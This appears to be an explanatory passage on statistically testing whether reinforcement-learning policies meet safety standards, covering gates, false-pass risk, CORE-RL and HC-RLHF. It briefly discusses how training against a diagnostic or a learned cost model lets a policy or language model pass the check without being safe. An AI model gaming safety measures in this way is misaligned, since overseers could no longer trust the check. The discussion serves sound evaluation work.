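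Checks on the weights may not reveal a missed cause. Yang and colleagues monitor the effective sample size, which falls when a few samples have most of the weight. In the example with the frozen sensor, all ten recorded breaches have the same weight, so the effective sample size would not fall.

Corso and colleagues' remedy is to train several proposals (the distributions from which the test draws its conditions), so each can cover a different kind of failure. They use the average of the proposals' probabilities to compute each episode's weight. An evaluator can also include the ordinary conditions as one of the proposals. If half of the episodes come from those conditions, no weight can exceed 2, which limits how much a single surprising breach can distort the estimate. However, a fault that the search has missed still appears no more often than in ordinary testing.

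Breaches found by a search give a reliable lower bound on the breach probability if the evaluator knows how likely the conditions that produce them are. Nazeri and colleagues add up the probabilities of the distinct harmful answers that their search finds in a language model. The total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, whichever search method they use. Suppose a robot always breaches its constraint when someone steps out at a certain blind corner, and someone does so in one episode out of 5,000. Its breach probability is then at least 0.02 per cent, so the evaluator can fail it if the limit is 0.01 per cent. If the search finds nothing, the evaluator still needs 29,956 ordinary episodes without a breach to show that the robot meets that limit.

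## Combining the measures into a compliance test

A compliance test is a rule that turns the measurements into a pass or a fail. Its false-pass risk is the chance that it passes a policy that doesn't meet the standard. An evaluator can keep this risk at a chosen level only by setting the rule before the trials, because someone who has already seen the results can usually find a threshold that the policy meets.

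### Writing the test

An evaluator could write a test for policies A and B in six steps.

1. State the claim and the conditions it covers. Here the claim has three parts. With exact sensor readings, the policy breaches its distance from the wall in at most 0.1 per cent of episodes. With a sensor error that stays constant within each episode and has a standard deviation of 5 cm, it does so in at most 1 per cent. It also reaches its goal in at least 95 per cent of episodes with exact readings. The claim covers one room with nobody else in it.
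2. Fix every threshold, including the near-breach threshold of 10 cm and the size of the sensor error. These should come from the harm a breach would do and from the sensor's specification, and not from how well A or B did in earlier trials.
3. Decide which measures can fail a policy. These are the gates, and the rest are diagnostics, which only prompt investigation.
4. Set the false-pass risk and work out the number of episodes. At a risk of 5 per cent per gate, the Clopper–Pearson bound allows one breach in 4,742 episodes with exact readings and none in 299 episodes with sensor error. The robot may also miss its goal in up to 210 of the 4,742 episodes.
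5. Freeze the policy and run new episodes. Episodes that helped to train the policy or choose the thresholds don't count.
6. Apply the rule as written.

Breach probability has to be a gate because the claim is about breaches. Task success should also be a gate, since a robot can avoid every breach by never moving. Near-breach rate and time in the boundary band are better as diagnostics, because a robot that docks precisely or works in a narrow passage can have many near-breaches and still control its distance well.

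A policy that doesn't pass may still meet the standard, so it helps to have a third verdict, "undecided". Adalat and colleagues treat a result as inconclusive when the required probability lies inside the confidence interval. In one of their simulated games, a player had to collect an apple without ever being zapped, with a probability of at least 80 per cent. The player managed it in 81.7 per cent of episodes, but the interval ran from 77.4 to 86.0 per cent, so the result was inconclusive. (These figures are averages over five training runs.)

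### Weighted scores and gates

A weighted score adds the measures together, so a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. Suppose a score gives half its weight to return, 30 per cent to the share of episodes without a breach when readings are exact, and 20 per cent to the same share when the sensor has an error of 5 cm. B has a return of 100 out of 100, and A has 91 because its route is longer. Their scores are

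$$\text{A: }0.5\times0.91+0.3\times1.00+0.2\times1.00=0.955,$$

$$\text{B: }0.5\times1.00+0.3\times1.00+0.2\times0.93=0.986.$$

B scores higher even though it breaches its limit in 7 per cent of episodes when the sensor is wrong. Its shorter route adds 0.045 points to its score, while the breaches subtract only 0.014. If the test set a maximum breach rate of 1 per cent, B would fail whatever its return.

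The driving benchmark nuPlan uses a mixture of the two. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the score blends progress, comfort and the smallest time to collision, but becomes zero if the car causes a collision. In general form, such a score is

$$S=G\sum_i w_i x_i ,$$

where the $x_i$ are the results on each measure, the $w_i$ are their weights, and $G$ is 0 after a collision that the car caused and 1 otherwise. Smooth driving can't offset a collision within the same drive.

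When scores are averaged across drives, high scores in some drives can still offset collisions in others. Suppose one policy scores 0.90 in each of 100 drives without a collision, while another causes collisions in two drives, scoring 0 in both, and scores 0.95 in the other 98. The second policy has the higher average, 0.931. To prevent this, the evaluator also needs a pass/fail limit on the policy's collision rate over all drives.

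Luo and colleagues object that a gated score becomes pass or fail as soon as a violation happens, so a light touch and a crash at full speed both get zero. The evaluator should therefore still record how large each violation was. A gate also doesn't rank the policies that pass it, but the evaluator can rank those by return afterwards.

### Several gates at once

If a policy must pass every gate, testing each gate at a false-pass risk of 5 per cent keeps the overall false-pass risk at or below 5 per cent, however many gates there are. A policy that doesn't meet the standard falls short on at least one requirement, and it passes the gate for that requirement at most 5 per cent of the time. Having to pass the other gates as well cannot raise its chance of passing the whole test.

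Each extra gate gives a good policy another chance to fail. If it passes each of five gates with 95 per cent probability, it may fail the whole test up to 25 per cent of the time. Longer tests that allow a few breaches reduce this problem, as they do for a single gate.

The calculation changes if the evaluator publishes a list of the standards that a policy has met and wants the whole list to be right. Suppose a policy narrowly fails all five standards and the evaluator tests each one independently at the 5 per cent level. The chance of at least one false entry is $1-0.95^5$, or about 23 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk among the claims, here 1 per cent each, so that the total can't exceed 5 per cent. Showing a breach probability of at most 0.1 per cent then takes 4,603 episodes without a breach instead of 2,995.

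The shares don't have to be equal, so a claim that is harder to test can have a larger one, but Adalat and colleagues require the evaluator to fix them before the trials. The claims don't have to be independent, so the evaluator can test all of them on the same episodes.

### Repeated looks at the data

Each extra stopping point raises the false-pass risk, as the earlier example with two of them showed. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, a method for testing policies whose inner workings the evaluator can't see, list the number of episodes needed to show a failure probability of at most 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. They suggest increasing the number of episodes only while a pass still looks feasible. If an evaluator used the first four rows of their list as successive chances to pass, a policy that fails in exactly 5 per cent of episodes would pass far too often:

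| Episodes so far | Failures allowed | Chance of having passed by now |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 9.9% |
| 77 | 1 | 14.5% |
| 105 | 2 | 17.6% |
| 132 | 3 | 19.9% |

Looking at the results four times doubles the false-pass risk from 10 to 20 per cent. GS and colleagues give no correction for this, although their own experiments avoided the problem because they used a fixed number of episodes. One correction is to plan four looks and allow each a risk of 2.5 per cent, which raises the number of clean episodes required at the first look from 45 to 72.

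### Choosing among many policies

The same thing happens when an evaluator tests many policies and keeps one that passes. Suppose 20 policies each just fail the standard, and the evaluator tests them independently at a risk of 5 per cent each. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{20}=64\% ,$$

and on average one of them does. A report that mentions only the successful policy would look the same as a report on a single policy that passed its only test.

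Choosing one policy from a preliminary run and testing it on new episodes usually takes fewer episodes than testing every policy. To rule out a breach probability of 0.1 per cent, the chosen policy needs 2,995 new episodes without a breach, whereas testing every policy at 0.25 per cent takes 5,989 for each. Adalat and colleagues used this approach when they selected the learning algorithm and player with the best results in each game. They then ran 1,000 new episodes for each of the five training runs, so any luck that helped a policy get chosen didn't affect the final estimate.

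If the chosen policy fails and the developer submits a new version, that is another chance to pass. The evaluator can allow for any number of attempts by setting the risk of wrongly passing a policy at 2.5 per cent for the first attempt and halving it for each later one, so that the total risk never exceeds 5 per cent. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, the first attempt needs 3,688 clean episodes, and each later attempt needs about 693 more than the one before.

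In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) avoid a separate correction for each policy by measuring the uncertainty in a model of the environment. They sample what happens after every action in every state and build a confidence set around each estimated probability. For any policy in a fixed class, they can then calculate the highest violation probability that these sets allow. The sets cover all the policies at once, so the bound remains valid for a policy chosen after seeing the data. However, the method needs a finite list of states and actions and a known limit on how many states can follow each action, conditions that a robot acting on camera images doesn't meet.

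### CORE-RL

GS and colleagues designed CORE-RL for a company that buys a policy from a supplier who won't reveal its code or training. The company can only send the policy observations and receive actions. An episode counts as a failure if the policy doesn't achieve the goal or if its total cost exceeds a budget $d$:

$$F=1\ \text{ if the goal is missed or }\ \sum_t c_t>d,\qquad F=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

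Combining the two conditions prevents a policy from passing by doing nothing, or by reaching the goal at any cost.

The evaluation covered two standard algorithms that ignore the cost, PPO and TRPO, and their Lagrangian versions, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag. Each was tested on three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. In two tasks, a point robot or a car drives to goals past hazards, and in the third, an ant-like robot runs under a speed constraint. Each policy ran for 10,000 episodes in each of nine settings, which combined three levels of observation noise with three levels of action noise, including zero for both.

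The overall confidence of 90 per cent is divided equally among the nine settings, so each bound has a confidence of about 98.9 per cent. A policy passes in a setting if the upper bound on its failure probability is at most 5 per cent. (This 5 per cent is the failure rate that the standard allows, not the false-pass risk.) Without noise, the policies failed in the following shares of episodes:

| Algorithm | Point robot | Car | Ant |
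|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.6% | 19.5% | 99.1% |
| TRPO | 12.3% | 19.7% | 99.9% |
| PPO-Lag | 7.8% | 13.7% | 80.9% |
| TRPO-Lag | 2.9% | 4.6% | 0.8% |

Only TRPO-Lag passed, and only with the point robot and the ant. Its car policy narrowly failed, with an upper bound of 5.1 per cent. Without the correction, at 90 per cent confidence for this setting alone, the bound would have been about 4.9 per cent and the policy would have passed.

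The correction is appropriate here because CORE-RL doesn't require a policy to pass in every setting. It lists the settings in which the policy passed as the conditions under which a buyer may use the policy, and this list depends on the results. But GS and colleagues apply the correction separately to each of three types of noise: normally distributed noise, uniform noise and a bounded disturbance that they call adversarial. Each set of nine bounds holds with 90 per cent confidence, which guarantees only 70 per cent confidence for all three sets together.

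No other algorithm passed in any setting. TRPO-Lag passed in this many settings out of nine:

| Type of noise | Point robot | Car | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Uniform | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Bounded "adversarial" | 9 | 2 | 7 |

No policy passed when its observations contained normal or uniform noise. The bounded disturbance did far less harm than the random noise, perhaps because only the random noise grows with the range of each input. The nine passes in the last row are therefore poor evidence that the point robot would withstand a real worst-case error.

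The car's results also show that a verdict is unstable near the threshold. The policy failed without noise but passed with normal noise in its actions, because failures fell from 460 in 10,000 episodes to 444 and 435. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. GS and colleagues describe the same policy as unreliable when its actions are delayed, but in their detailed results it passes in all six settings with a delay of two or five steps. Its mean reward fell by about a fifth at the longest delay, but the failure definition doesn't count lost reward.

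A test of safety alone would have been badly misleading for the ant. Without noise, PPO exceeded the cost budget in 97.5 per cent of episodes and failed at its task in 16 per cent. With normally distributed noise of size 0.05 in its observations, it never exceeded the budget, but it failed at its task in 86 per cent of episodes.

PPO with the point robot did the opposite. Adding uniform noise of size 0.05 to the observations raised its safety failures from 10.6 to 24.7 per cent of 10,000 episodes. This increase is about 27 times the standard error of the difference, so chance can't explain it. Normal noise of the same size gave 25.6 per cent. However, GS and colleagues trained only one policy per algorithm and task, so the result shows only that this PPO policy is sensitive to noise.

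An episode in these tests can also breach a hard constraint and still count as safe, because it fails only if its cost exceeds the budget $d$. The budget was 100, so if each unsafe step has a cost of 1, an episode with 100 unsafe steps passes. The Lagrangian policies had trained with a mean cost limit of 25. With the point robot, TRPO-Lag's upper bound averaged 3.3 per cent over the nine settings with the bounded disturbance, but 47.5 per cent when GS and colleagues lowered the budget to 25. To test a hard constraint, an evaluator would set $d$ to zero.

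CORE-RL combines task failure, cost and noise, but leaves out margins, near-breaches and dwell time. No agreed standard seems to combine all six measures. GS and colleagues write that the field lacks a standardised framework for accepting or rejecting a policy without seeing its code. They don't survey existing standards, though, so a particular industry may have one.

### Training a policy to pass

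A valid test rarely passes a policy that is exactly at the limit, so Lu and Yi's second algorithm, which learns from complete episodes, trains against a stricter limit than the test uses. If the limit on the violation probability is $\delta$ and the chosen margin is $\rho$, training aims for at most $\delta-2\rho$. The test then uses new episodes and accepts the policy if its observed violation rate is at most $\delta-\rho/2$. Otherwise, the test returns "unresolved".

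For example, with a limit of 5 per cent and a margin of 1 percentage point, the training target is 3 per cent, and a policy passes the test if its observed violation rate is at most 4.5 per cent. A policy whose true violation probability is 4 per cent or less will pass if the observed rate is within half a percentage point of it. For one constraint and a risk of 5 per cent, the formula $2\ln(2/0.05)/\rho^2$ gives about 74,000 test episodes. Lu and Yi don't guarantee that training will produce a policy that passes.

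*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In the paper's method, HC-RLHF, people compare pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmfulness. One neural network learns from these comparisons to score helpfulness, and another, the cost model, to score harmfulness.

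The method divides the available prompts into two sets. It trains the language model on the first set, to be as helpful as possible while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the mean harmfulness score within its limit. It then tests the model on the second set. If the $m$ answers in the test have a mean score of $\bar C$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the upper bound is

$$U=\bar C+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} ,$$

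where $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a quantile of Student's t distribution, about 1.65 for a risk of 5 per cent and a large $m$. The model passes if $U$ is within the limit. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the original model.

If the limit is zero and a model's scores have a mean of $-0.3$ and a standard deviation of 2, $U$ would be $-0.14$ after 400 answers, and the model would pass. After only 100 answers, $U$ would be $+0.03$, and the model would not pass. Chittepu and colleagues applied the method to three language models with about 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that it produced safe models with high probability.

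The formula assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for large samples unless very harmful answers are rare. Suppose 99.8 per cent of answers score $-0.1$ and the rest, which are very harmful, score $+100$. The true mean is $+0.1$, above the limit, but a sample of 400 answers has a 45 per cent chance of including no very harmful ones, in which case the model would pass. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version with Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume normality but requires bounded scores.

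The test also checks a mean, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones. It uses the cost model's scores, which may differ from the harm people would see. The cost model learns only from comparisons of which of two answers is worse. Adding the same number to every score would fit those comparisons equally well, so they don't determine which score should separate acceptable answers from harmful ones. Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this problem, and it may not reveal answers the cost model wrongly scores as harmless. The language model was trained to get low scores from the same cost model, so it may have learned to produce such answers. To check, people would have to judge a sample of the test answers themselves.

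### The verdict on A and B

The table gives the expected results for A and B under the test planned at the start, assuming both reach their goal in 99 per cent of episodes.

| Measure | Rule | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches with exact readings | Gate: at most 1 in 4,742 episodes | 0.001 expected, passes | 0.15 expected, passes |
| Breaches with a sensor error of 5 cm | Gate: none in 299 episodes | 0.003 expected, passes | 21 expected, fails |
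| Missed goals | Gate: at most 210 in 4,742 episodes | 47 expected, passes | 47 expected, passes |
| Episodes with a margin below 10 cm | Diagnostic: investigate above 10% | 0.009% | 84% |
| Steps in the boundary band | Diagnostic: investigate above 10 per episode | almost none | 42 |

A passes the whole test, but B fails at the gate with sensor error. B has about a 99 per cent chance of passing the first gate, but less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing the one with sensor error. Its result is a fail rather than "undecided" because 21 breaches in 299 episodes put the lower confidence bound above 4 per cent, and the permitted rate is 1 per cent.

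The diagnostics point to B's small margin as the cause. If B kept an average margin of 20 cm with the same spread, its breach probability with sensor error would fall to 0.01 per cent, and it would pass this gate about 97 times in 100.

The developer could instead fit a better sensor and change the claim to match. With an error of 2 cm, B breaches in 0.2 per cent of episodes, which meets the standard. B would still have only an even chance of completing 299 episodes without a breach, so the evaluator should plan a larger test. With about 1,050 episodes and up to five breaches allowed, B would pass 96 times in 100 and the false-pass risk would remain 5 per cent.

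B's pass on the first gate also depends on the simulator's exact record of positions. If the evaluator repeated this test on a real robot with an instrument whose error is 1 cm, and counted every episode inside the 1.6 cm guard band as a breach, B would have about 11 counted breaches in 4,742 episodes. It would fail, almost always because of false rejections, while A would still pass.

### Diagnostics that become training targets

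After B fails, the developer might train a new policy with a penalty for every step at which the margin is below 10 cm. The policy's limit to approach then becomes 10 cm, as with an enlarged hazard region. Suppose the resulting policy, C, has a smallest margin per episode that averages 11.5 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average smallest margin | 40 cm | 8 cm | 11.5 cm |
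| Episodes with a near-breach | 0.009% | 84% | 0.1% |
| Breaches with a sensor error of 5 cm | 0.001% | 7% | 1.1% |

C's near-breach rate is far closer to A's than to B's, but C is about a thousand times as likely as A to breach its limit when the sensor is wrong, and it doesn't meet the 1 per cent standard. Before the penalty was introduced, a low near-breach rate at 10 cm was evidence that a policy generally stayed well away from the wall. For C, a low rate shows mainly that training achieved its target, so it is no longer independent evidence of a wide margin.

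The developer can keep the penalty if the evaluator relies on a different measure, such as the full near-breach curve or the sensor-error gate. The gate would fail C about 96 times in 100, but it can become a training target too if the developer trains with the exact errors used in the test. To reduce this risk, the evaluator can add errors of other sizes and patterns within the claimed conditions, choosing them in advance and withholding them from the developer until the test.

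### After retraining or a change in conditions

A pass applies only to the exact policy tested. Even brief further training changes the network's weights, and the new policy may behave differently in states where the old one was safe, so the new policy needs new episodes for every gate. The old results can help plan the new test, for instance by showing which conditions produced the smallest margins.

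A policy that hasn't changed can also stop meeting its standard when its surroundings change. GS and colleagues varied the conditions for the car policy that TRPO-Lag had trained:

| Conditions | Episodes that failed |
|---|---|
| Original, without noise | 4.6% |
| Mass and friction up to 25% higher or lower | 4.6–5.3% |
| "Mild" changes to the layout | 18.9% |
| "Hard" changes to the layout | 15.8% |

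Large changes in the car's mass and friction made little difference to the failure rate, but a layout change labelled "mild" quadrupled it. The "mild" layouts also caused more failures than the "hard" ones. An evaluator can't safely judge which changes are too small to matter without testing them.

Some changes don't require repeating the whole test. If engineers replace only A's range sensor, and the error-response curve already covers the new sensor's errors, the evaluator can read the new breach probability from the curve. A different room requires new episodes for all three gates, because the routes, passages and time spent near walls will be different. The same applies if people start to use the room, since the claim covered only an empty one.
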